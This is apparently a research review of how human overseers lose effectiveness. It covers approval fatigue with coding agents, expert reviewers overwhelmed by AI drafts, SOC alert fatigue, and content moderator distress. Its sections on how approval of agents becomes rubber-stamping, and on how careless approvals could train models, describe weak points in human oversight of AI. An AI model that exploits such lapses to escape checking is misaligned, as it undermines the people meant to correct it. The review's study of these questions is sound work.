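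Participants' goals seem to have affected how they felt about the work. One participant checked answers that had received full marks, because this seemed efficient, but felt guilty about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students who might fail because the AI had graded them too strictly, and had a better experience than the others. Some participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

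The second participant's goal made the work more meaningful but would also have left some errors uncorrected. The participant believed that getting too many points did not hurt a student. A reviewer who thinks this way needs much stronger evidence to lower a grade than to raise one. High morale might therefore help such a reviewer catch most of the unfairly low grades, while most of the unfairly high ones might still get through.

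These workshops recorded participants' feelings and their own accounts of what they did. The researchers were collecting ideas for interfaces, so they analysed what people said and drew, not how many wrong grades each person found. Twenty minutes is also too short to reveal demoralization, meaning the loss of the will to do a job well. The participants were reacting to a new role, and a few felt more positive about it. One felt less lonely because the AI shared responsibility for the grades, and some hoped to save time.

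### Approval fatigue

An overseer can also stop checking without feeling useless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities people need to do it well. The approval fatigue familiar from coding agents is part of this process.

The user of a coding agent has to finish a piece of work while also guarding against the agent's mistakes, which means interrupting that work. Judging a single request properly takes slow, deliberate thought, because the user has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan, its earlier steps and the possible consequences of the next one. A long run of routine requests encourages quick decisions, and people find it hard to switch between quick and deliberate thinking in the middle of a task.

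Experienced developers therefore rely on shortcuts. According to interviews that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its automated tests. Both habits save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Mitchell and colleagues also quote developers who found the approval process stultifying or felt they were babysitting the agent. These developers chose to describe their habits and feelings, so their accounts can't show how common either is.

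Approval rates record behaviour more directly, but they don't measure how many faults people miss. Anthropic's figure of 97% for Claude Code could come from careful or careless users. If two users each review 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and each refuses 30, both approve 97%. Yet one might refuse all 20 dangerous requests and 10 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one.

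| | Approval rate | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 97% | 20 of 20 | 10 of 980 |
| Second user | 97% | 0 of 20 | 30 of 980 |

Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Planted test cases make this possible, and Anthropic used them in its experiment with paid testers. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is the most direct evidence here that people's oversight of AI can get worse as they do it.

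But it is weak evidence about morale. Refusing a command stopped it at once, so the testers had little reason to believe that refusing was futile. Habit or inattention alone could make their performance decline. So a manager who sees an overseer approve everything can't infer that the overseer is demoralized, and the overseer may be quite content with the job.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that poor oversight might affect later models. Developers often train AI systems on people's responses, so if they treat approval as a sign that an action was good, careless approvals could teach a model to repeat bad actions. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how large this effect would be.

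### "AI brain fry"

The largest of these studies, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), mostly concerns ordinary employees, not people with a formal oversight role. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where several of the researchers work, describes the respondents as employees of large companies.

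Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had ever experienced this kind of fatigue. The question was yes-or-no, so that figure includes both people who felt it once and people who had felt it every day for months. People described a buzzing feeling, difficulty concentrating, slower decisions and headaches. ITPro reported that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, followed by human resources at 19% and software development at 18%. Among managers and leaders it was about 9%. The survey covered fewer than 1,500 people across many occupations, so the figures for any single occupation are probably imprecise.

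The workers most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents. They were often enthusiastic early adopters, and BCG's Julie Bedard told Axios that the researchers had seen the problem in people considered high performers. Brain fry therefore differs from demoralization, because it can affect someone who likes AI, believes the work is useful and takes on too much of it.

In the survey, Bedard and colleagues also found that burnout scores were lower where AI replaced routine tasks, but mental fatigue did not fall similarly. BCG suggests that handing over repetitive tasks spares people emotional exhaustion, while supervising the AI still requires intense concentration. A company that tracked only burnout might conclude that its staff were doing better even as they became too tired to check the AI properly.

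According to Fortune (2026), survey respondents who used three or fewer AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported a sharp drop. There may be a limit on how many tools a person can supervise, or people with demanding or badly organized jobs may both take up more tools and feel less productive. A survey of this kind can't easily separate the two explanations.

The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* describes the consequences as measurable, including higher error rates. The survey measured people's feelings and intention to quit, along with an association between fatigue and errors. For oversight, it is only indirect evidence about missed faults, because workers can't report the faults they missed.

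### Experts who let things go

The tutors had time to review conversations but little power to change the assistant. Expert reviewers in offices may have the opposite problem, because their corrections change a report immediately but they may not have time to correct the next one.

In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe how generative AI has shifted work from the people who write documents to the experts who check them. Writers once did about 80% of the work on an advanced draft, and reviewers did the rest. With AI, the writer may now do less than 20%. Someone who knows little about the subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert needs hours to read and correct it.

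This can quickly overwhelm reviewers. If each report takes half an hour to produce and four hours to check, one person working an eight-hour day could produce 16 reports, which would need 64 hours of checking, or a full day's work from eight experts. A company with only two experts could have them spend an hour on each report, or check four properly and leave 12 unread.

Tate and Yang say that reviewers sometimes cope by letting things go. This could make them miss faults, but it isn't necessarily a sign of low morale, because a conscientious reviewer with too little time would have to do the same. Tate and Yang also report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among experts at organizations they spoke with, so overload may reduce both the time people have and their willingness to use it well.

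Turnover could make matters worse, and staff surveys would not show it. Tate and Yang warn that companies may replace departing experts with junior staff who trust AI output more and approve it faster. The quality of checking might then fall while average morale improves, because the unhappy experts have left and their replacements find the work easy.

Their article is a commentary based on an industry panel for business students and on conversations with organizations. It does not give the number of reviewers, explain how they were chosen or count the errors that got through. Its account of overload is plausible and identifies behaviour that researchers could measure, but it can't establish how often reviewers let faults pass.

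### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several staff at AISI had taken leave for mental health reasons or received professional counselling. This account comes from four unnamed people. The South Korean newspaper ETNews relayed the report in 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?").

The four pointed to the intense work of testing new models before release, and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The intense work is ordinary overwork, which managers could reduce with more staff or longer deadlines. Worry about the technology's pace is closer to helplessness, because a tester can report that a model is dangerous but has little control over how fast companies build the next one. A lighter workload might relieve the tester's exhaustion without easing that worry.

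Four people with direct knowledge can be right about colleagues' distress, but they may know the worst cases best. Some employees in most workplaces take mental health leave, so several reported cases don't by themselves show that AISI's staff were unusually unwell. The ETNews headline also mentions resignations, which can have other causes, including anger at an employer.

Leave and counselling are signs of distress among the institute's staff, but they do not measure how well the staff test models. Someone who becomes ill from worrying about what a model might do may have been checking it more carefully than anyone else. In that case, the main danger to oversight would be that the person leaves and nobody equally skilled takes over.

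## Security operations centres: false alarms, little authority and burnout

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Software raises alarms, and analysts decide which of them matter. Researchers have studied these analysts for more than ten years, so there is more evidence about their morale than about the morale of people who oversee AI. The analysts' work is most like that of OpenAI's reviewers, who also start from what an automated tool has flagged. It is less like approving a coding agent's commands, because an attack can go ahead without an analyst's approval.

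### An analyst's shift

Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, in *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (2014), describe a corporate centre in the United States that watched about 350,000 devices around the clock. It had 20 first-level analysts and two second-level analysts, who each worked four ten-hour shifts a week. Software gathered records from firewalls and other equipment, compared them with threat patterns that engineers had written, and queued the matches.

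A first-level analyst, the "pilot", claimed an alarm from the queue and had three minutes to deal with it. If the alarm was false, the pilot could ask the engineers to change the pattern that triggered it, or hide further alarms from the same machine for a few hours. If it looked suspicious, the pilot could put an address on a watch list or open a case. Anything that needed more than three minutes went to a "co-pilot", who investigated it in depth and could ask second-level analysts for help. The pilot and co-pilot swapped roles every two hours. First-level analysts handled the mildest cases alone, while the most severe ones could involve the legal authorities.

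Escalating an alarm is often right, but it moves work to fewer people. If each first-level analyst in this centre had escalated one more alarm per shift, each second-level analyst would have received ten more.

The people who ran the centre knew that false alarms could bury real attacks, so they tested each new source of alarms in a separate channel before adding it to the main queue. But they did not want software to rank the alarms and show only those above a threshold, because they thought a person should judge every one.

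### How little authority keeps analysts unskilled

Analysts are busy and wary of outsiders, so interviews with them tend to be shallow. Sundaramurthy's group instead had an anthropologist train computer science students to observe a workplace from the inside. Over more than four years, the students worked as analysts in five centres, two at universities and three in companies. Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) write in *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* that they had expected exciting investigations under time pressure but found boredom within a few weeks. The first student spent two to three hours a day searching logs to work out when and where malware had struck, and soon burned out.

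Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain burnout as a cycle. Managers give powers such as privileged access to user accounts only to skilled analysts, because a careless person could do damage with them. Analysts who lack those powers and must follow the written procedure handle only routine cases, so they get no practice with attacks that look new. People learn from varied incidents, and learning gives them a sense of purpose, so narrow work stops them improving and lowers their morale. Since their skills stay low, managers still have no reason to trust them with more powers.

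This can happen without anyone behaving badly. A manager who keeps a beginner away from sensitive accounts is being careful, and the harm appears only when the beginner is still inexperienced two years later.

Sundaramurthy and colleagues illustrate the problem with Adam, a composite of several analysts. Adam tried to investigate alarms properly when he started, but kept hearing that he had "no access". He now escalates whatever is difficult and closes the rest. When an interesting alarm finally appears, one search times out and another returns nothing. His manager has responded to his complaints about the tools by telling him to "document that".

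Adam feels powerless because he can't see the records that would reveal attacks. He would miss those attacks even if he were cheerful, so it is hard to attribute missed attacks to burnout. A centre that withholds access could have both unhappy analysts and poor detection without either causing the other.

A centre's need to justify its budget conflicts with its job of stopping attacks, and this makes the cycle worse. To persuade senior managers to keep paying for it, the centre needs figures, such as the number of alarms each analyst closes in a day. An analyst who spends three minutes on each alarm can close 20 in an hour, while a colleague who spends that hour on one odd alarm and uncovers an intrusion closes only one. Because the figures directly affect the budget, managers tend to concentrate on them, and analysts lose the time and freedom they need for cases they could learn from.

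The cycle can also run in the other direction. The researchers built a tool that collected the basic facts about each malware alarm, which cut ten minutes of work to ten seconds and left analysts more time for difficult cases. But the centre's manager saw how easy the tool was and told a compliance analyst to handle malware too, which was not his job. The tool was still too technical for him, so the researchers redesigned it for everyone in the centre to use.

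The students' experience is good evidence that the job was dull and that analysts had little power. The cycle is an interpretation of their field notes, and nobody measured its links separately. Sundaramurthy and colleagues say that analysts stuck on repetitive tasks catch the easy threats but ignore more dangerous ones, but they do not count missed attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that a network produces 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless events. The share of its alarms that are real is

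(10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 99,990 × 0.01) ≈ 1%.

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms, and 1,000 of them are false. Checking them all at three minutes each would fill five ten-hour shifts. Only a much lower rate of false alarms would help with this workload. Making the detector catch every attack would hardly change it.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
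|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At three minutes per alert, an analyst who read every alert would need about 50 ten-hour shifts to find one that was.

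In the invented example, an analyst who closed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time. A manager who judged by accuracy or the number of alarms closed would think this analyst excellent. The same arithmetic applies to reviewing chatbot conversations or any other material in which serious faults are rare.

Alert fatigue means responding less to alarms after many that needed no action. It is a problem when people skip alarms that are worth checking, but not every ignored alarm is a sign of fatigue. Suppose that missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as spending the time to check an alarm. An alarm is then worth checking if it has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. An analyst should check a type of alarm that is real 1% of the time, but can reasonably skip one that is real 0.01% of the time unless something else about it looks suspicious.

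### Whether false alarms bother analysts

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 workers at security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate.

In most of those alarms, the software had correctly detected something that turned out to be legitimate. Analysts called these "benign triggers" to distinguish them from false alarms. For example, one tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java, which many companies had. Other alarms came from crude rules. One customer set off an alarm for a database attack whenever it sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command.

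A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, but analysts need to know the customer's business to dismiss a benign trigger, which is a correct alarm set off by legitimate activity. Analysts at outsourced centres often lack this knowledge because it depends on what their customers choose to share. They may also have no authority to act on what they find. These limits did not necessarily make them report less, as a sense of futility would have. One engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to raise alarms with the customer, so they raised a lot of them to be safe. Fear of blame had lowered their threshold for reporting.

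In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion about false positives. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. Staff corrected the rules as they went. A more common complaint was that they could not see which devices were on the network.

| Complaint | Analysts | Managers |
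|---|---|---|
| Poor view of devices and network | 71% | 60% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |
| Tools that malfunction | 38% | 67% |
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Too many false positives | 13% | 20% |

The sample is so small that a single manager makes up 10% of the managers, and the gaps could easily be smaller or larger elsewhere. But the disagreement over performance measures fits what the students had seen from the inside. One analyst said that managers counted events without considering how many were false, which made the centre seem to be improving. Another participant had ideas for using threat information but no way to suggest them to supervisors. Kokulu and colleagues advise managers to explain why they use their measures, partly because analysts feel unfairly treated.

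The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An analyst who thinks the tool is working properly when harmless activity sets off an alarm could say that false positives are rare and still spend all day dismissing useless alarms. The samples also differed. Thirteen of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 participants worked in centres that belonged to the organization they protected, where staff can often find out quickly whether odd behaviour is legitimate. Five of Alahmadi and colleagues' seven centres served outside customers. Managers also chose some of the analysts who took part in the earlier study, which may have favoured contented ones.

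The number of false alarms probably affects analysts' morale less than whether they can do something about them. Analysts who can fix a bad rule themselves can stop its false alarms the same day, while those who need a customer's permission have to keep handling them until they get it. Neither study shows that false alarms demoralize people more than lack of influence does.

### Evidence of missed attacks

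Most of this research records how analysts feel. There is much less evidence that their feelings make them miss attacks, and even the best-known failure is ambiguous. In 2013 hackers stole credit card data from customers of Target, an American retailer. A new $1.6 million tool had detected the malware, and staff in Bangalore had alerted the main centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but Kokulu and colleagues say the reason is unknown.

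According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), few researchers had published quantitative experiments on analysts' performance. The paper introduced software for running them. In one such experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), 51 people judged simulated alarms. Half of the alarms shown to one group were false, compared with the great majority of those shown to the other. The group with fewer false alarms was 39% faster and had about 60% higher precision (the share of alarms identified as attacks that were real).

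The difference in precision could arise even if false alarms didn't make people worse at the task. Suppose an analyst flags 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. With 50 of each, she flags 40 attacks and 10 false alarms, so her precision is 80%. With 10 attacks and 90 false alarms, she flags 8 and 18, and her precision falls to 31%, although her sensitivity and threshold haven't changed. The slower group also doesn't seem to have stopped caring, since people who have given up usually hurry. Roden and colleagues suggest that analysts put catching attacks ahead of avoiding false alarms, and may even get comfortable with many false alarms because they learn from them what normal activity looks like. A short experiment can't show whether that lasts for months.

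Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, asked 12 employees of a working centre whether alarms from that centre pointed to true security problems. The employees answered correctly 83% of the time but could rarely justify their answers correctly. This matters for Sundaramurthy and colleagues' cycle, because an analyst who can't explain a good decision will find it hard to teach a beginner or persuade a manager. The study doesn't show how burnout affects accuracy, since that would require comparing the same people, or similar ones, at different levels of burnout.

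Even claims about alert fatigue rest partly on analysts' impressions. Ndichu and colleagues define it in measurable terms, including the share of alarms that nobody investigates and the fall in accuracy over a shift, but their main academic source for the fall in accuracy is a set of interviews with analysts by Alahmadi and colleagues. Ndichu and colleagues also found that only a small part of the 87 core studies in their survey of AI tools for screening alarms came from working centres.

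Research on burnout among other security staff has the same gap. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (Rangarajan, Nobles and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with ten former cyber operators at the US National Security Agency. Eight spoke enthusiastically about the mission and several called it addictive, but many had suffered from stress and poor sleep. Most left because their careers had naturally moved on, and work-life balance was the next most common reason. Rangarajan and colleagues warn that tired operators will make poorer decisions, which is plausible, but the interviews did not measure decisions. The operators also did not monitor alarms, and their burnout came with devotion to the job rather than a feeling that it was pointless.

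Burnout among SOC analysts could do harm that tests of individual analysts would not reveal. An analyst tired of an alarm can silence it by adding an exclusion to its detection rule. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he could eliminate every false positive this way but would miss some real attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in rule collections. An attack that matches an old exclusion raises no alarm, so even a rested, motivated analyst on the next shift would miss it.

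Researchers could test more directly whether a team finds fewer attacks when it is unhappy. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a centre's data and scoring analysts' reports on them. Researchers could compare those scores with regular measures of the team's morale. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that SOC work causes boredom and distress, moderate evidence that distress makes analysts leave, and weak evidence that it makes those who stay miss attacks.

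### Language models and a new worry

Language models can do much of the dull work that the students complained about, but they give analysts something new to check. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued the models for writing reports and summarizing threat information, but most did not trust them with central decisions such as whether an incident was an attack. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

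The participants' main fear had shifted from false alarms to a model dismissing a real attack and an analyst accepting its answer. A chief security officer said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all interviews, though it was one of five risks the interviewers had suggested. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

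Participants named burnout and fatigue as one cause of over-reliance, along with inexperience, time pressure and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. A manager described a gradual change in which the model works well, somebody skips a review, and skipping becomes a habit. As with Claude Code's permission requests, a contented analyst could form the same habit. Thurner and colleagues collected opinions and did not test whether anybody missed an attack.

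Two other groups of researchers put models into working centres. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a large university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an AI companion. It looked up evidence about an alarm in the centre's systems and drafted a report, but could not change anything in them. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

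Reuse is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate. Most of the centre's alarms were harmless, so a companion that called every alarm harmless would also have been right most of the time. Banstola and colleagues made the evidence easy to check, which should have helped analysts catch errors, but the figures do not show how often analysts caught them.

The companion may have improved morale more than it improved anything else the researchers measured. Analysts could rewrite its standing instructions themselves and see the result in the next investigation, whereas the statistics tutors waited eight weeks for a single update. Analysts who shaped the companion more also became more comfortable trusting it. Their influence may have created the trust, or analysts who already liked the companion may have put more work into it. If influence did create the trust, giving overseers more control could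 reduce their helplessness while making them defer more to the AI.

For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, where analysts moved from scepticism to regular use of tools they had helped to design. This study too shows adoption but gives little evidence of better detection, which does not always follow from use. Hahn and colleagues also cite an earlier AI tool that explained its conclusions but was little used and did not make analysts more accurate.

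Models could improve or worsen the cycle of skill and authority. They can give beginners time for more interesting work, as the ten-second tool did, and one company in Thurner and colleagues' study used a model to train new staff faster. But beginners who always receive a finished analysis may never learn to do the analysis themselves. One analyst feared that a generation would rely on models completely. Several participants thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. If they are right, centres will need skills that beginners don't practise when a model does the analysis for them.

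Most participants in the study by Thurner and colleagues wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Whether this is wise depends on how many attacks a model misses. If the detector in the earlier example had to double its false alarms to catch the last 1% of attacks, analysts would face about 10,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. If doubling its false alarms instead let it catch the half of attacks it had been missing, they would face only about 200.

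## Content moderation: distress, quotas and moderators who adopt what they review

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media and other platforms break the rules. Like OpenAI's reviewers and the analysts in security operations centres, they work through items that users or software have flagged. Many more people do this work than oversee AI, and researchers have measured moderators' distress more thoroughly. Journalists have reported that some moderators come to believe the material they review, which would be a serious problem if it happened to people who oversee AI.

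### Seconds per decision

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. At that pace, an eight-hour shift without breaks would contain between 960 and 2,880 decisions. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on a two-minute video sees a quarter of it, or half at double speed, so she could miss a violation no matter how much she cared about finding it.

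Platforms write the rules and often change them, but typically leave hiring and managing moderators to outsourcing companies. In 2019, Facebook's contract moderators in the United States earned $15 an hour, or about $28,000 a year (Kelleher, 2019, *Facebook Content Moderators Take Home Minimum Wage, Anxiety, and Trauma, Report Says*).

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, interviewed 15 people who had moderated for TikTok or Meta through outsourcing companies in Africa. Managers there track each moderator's utilization rate, the share of time spent using the review system, and send warning letters when it drops. One moderator had about 20 reported videos to review in an hour. When he finished early, he had to keep refreshing an empty queue to maintain his rate, so he could not use the spare time to rest.

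Managers also score moderators' accuracy. If an auditor grades the decisions, the score measures agreement with the auditor, so it can't reveal a mistake that the moderator and the auditor both make.

Most of these moderators have what Karasek called a high-strain job, with heavy demands and little control over their work. Some have learned that complaining is useless. One described to Abdelkadir and colleagues what happened after he reported problems to the platform's visiting representatives: "Nothing will happen. The next day, nothing." Some counsellors passed moderators' concerns to senior managers, who did not act on them either.

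### How distressed moderators are

Two surveys measured moderators' distress with the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week that is scored from 0 to 40. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa.

| Group | People | Average distress score |
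|---|---|---|
| Moderators at the entertainment company | 160 | 10.7 |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 44 | 17.2 |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 34 | 21.1 |
| Former Meta moderators in Africa | 49 | 25.9 |

The first group's distress relative to the public is less clear because estimates of the general-population average differ. Spence and DeMarco give 4.7, which would make their moderators more than twice as distressed as other people, while Abdelkadir and colleagues give 9.9, which would make the same moderators about average. The African moderators score well above both figures.

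The African sample probably overstates how distressed moderators there are. The researchers recruited people through online groups for moderators, where those with grievances may be easier to find, and they left out current Meta moderators to avoid exposing them to scrutiny at work. Spence and DeMarco reached 80% of one company's workforce, so their figures describe that company well, but it may be a better employer than most.

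The former TikTok moderators were more distressed than the current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues see this as evidence of lasting harm, but the most distressed people may also leave first, or unemployment may make people unhappy. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

Questionnaires also produce higher rates of illness than clinical interviews do. In *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), five of 19 American moderators scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only one met the criteria when assessed by trained interviewers. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. The paper describes this as an eightfold difference in risk, but that estimate is based on only three cases.

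Distress doesn't always rise with time in the job. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, from their first months. Their symptoms of trauma from other people's suffering stayed about the same for more than a year, and burnout rose by about one point on a scale from 10 to 50. TaskUs had screened them before hiring and gave them resilience training. But the study had no control group, the researchers worked for TaskUs, and only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey. If the most distressed moderators had resigned by then, the averages could hide a rise in distress.

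### Disturbing material and bad conditions

Disturbing material does seem to distress moderators. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored between four and five points higher on distress than those who saw it less often. An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, also found that distress rose with exposure. But in Spence and DeMarco's data, moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who almost never saw it, so the harm may come mainly from never having a day without it.

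Exposure alone probably doesn't explain why moderators in Africa are so much more distressed. Only 29% of Spence and DeMarco's moderators saw distressing content daily. If the other 71% had too, and each had become 4.6 points more distressed as a result, the group's average would have risen by about 3.3 points (0.71 × 4.6), to 14. Current TikTok moderators in Africa averaged 17.2. The remaining gap may be due to working conditions, how the researchers recruited people, or worse material. About two-thirds of the African sample saw distressing content several times a day.

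The 15 interviews provide most of the evidence about working conditions in Africa. Moderators described low pay, contracts that managers ended with two days' notice, and expired work permits that left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from talking to friends and family about the work, and many believed company counsellors told managers what moderators had said to them. One moderator calculated that two counsellors could see about 42 people a day when more than 200 were on shift. But the survey did not measure control, quotas or support, so it can't show how much each affects distress.

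Gauthier and colleagues asked 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America, how many hours a day they spent on distressing material and whether their employer took wellbeing seriously. Moderators who reported a poorer workplace culture tended to report more depression, but those who spent longer on distressing material did not clearly do so. The researchers conclude that the amount of exposure is not the main risk.

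The figures don't quite support that conclusion. People who spent three more hours a day on distressing material scored about 0.8 points higher on a 27-point depression scale. Those who rated their workplace culture ten points worse, on a scale from 13 to 91, scored about 0.9 points higher. The two gaps are nearly the same size, and the main difference is that the estimate for hours was less certain, partly because most people in the study spent four hours a day or less on such material. Depressed people may also judge their employers more harshly. In the smaller American sample, workplace culture did not predict who would be depressed three months later.

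The surveys suggest that disturbing material and poor support both make moderators unhappy, but they do not show which matters more. They provide almost no evidence about control over the pace of work. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies of reviewers' wellbeing and little agreement about what to measure.

### People who label data and rate AI answers

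The same people often work in moderation and AI training. Abdelkadir and colleagues describe how Sama, an outsourcing company that moderated Facebook in Kenya, also had workers there label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that workers on ChatGPT had joined moderators for TikTok and Meta in demanding that the companies face up to the harm the work had done.

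People who work with milder material can also have poor mental health. In Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group of data labellers and technical support staff, 31% scored above the cutoff for depression, compared with 42% of the American moderators. The comparison group was also more likely to drink at hazardous levels (10 of 26, against 2 of 19 moderators). Some of the group dealt with frustrated customers all day, which may partly explain these results. The study has no separate results for people who rate AI answers, and more than half of the group earned at least $90,000 a year, so the findings may not apply to poorly paid raters elsewhere.

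Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators spent years looking at the worst of social media without being told that their work was used to train AI. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include knowing enough to recognize what would reduce a risk. A moderator who thinks she is only removing a post, when she is also teaching a system what to remove, doesn't know how far the effects of a careless decision could spread.

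The same systems now threaten moderators' jobs. According to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026), TikTok is replacing moderators with AI, and workers it has dismissed are contesting this. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. In September 2026, a union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation. More than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

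Disputes in Kenya are more about health and intimidation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes moderators in Nairobi who say the work damaged their mental health. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that thirty former Meta moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, and that one accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing people who did not comply. These are allegations, and none of them concerns how accurately people moderated or labelled.

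### Moderators who believed the conspiracy theories

The claim that moderators adopt the views in the content they review goes back largely to one article in The Verge, *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019). The article covered Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook content in Arizona, and drew on interviews with a dozen current and former employees, according to WFAE, an American public radio station.

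Six workers told Newton that conspiracy theories were often well received at work (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2019). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, one moderator heard colleagues doubt that the survivors had really been there. Some looked up the theories online when they should have been reviewing posts. An auditor walked around promoting the idea that the Earth is flat, and a former employee had begun to question parts of the Holocaust, according to Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019). In an interview on Public Radio Tulsa (2019), Newton said that one person no longer believed 9/11 was a terrorist attack.

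Six people said the theories were popular, but only about two described a change in their own beliefs. The claim has become familiar because later articles and academic papers repeat these interviews, but they add no new evidence. The interviews also can't show that reviewing posts caused the change. Moderators may have picked up the theories from a persuasive colleague, or been inclined to believe them before they took the job.

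Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed moderators whose outlook had changed in a different way. One former moderator began to picture family and friends as the people in the videos, and another stopped walking in the evening after reviewing violence against women. They came to see the world as more dangerous after watching an unrepresentative part of it, though they did not accept false claims. This sense of danger might make them flag posts more readily, whereas someone who believes a conspiracy theory would flag posts about it less.

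### The illusory truth effect

Reviewing false claims could make people believe them through the well-studied illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be truer when they have seen it before. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this on 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. Each moderator first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

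The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, which is the 7.1% relative increase that Lin and colleagues report. In 1,000 judgements, a moderator would call about 32 more headlines true because they had seen them once before.

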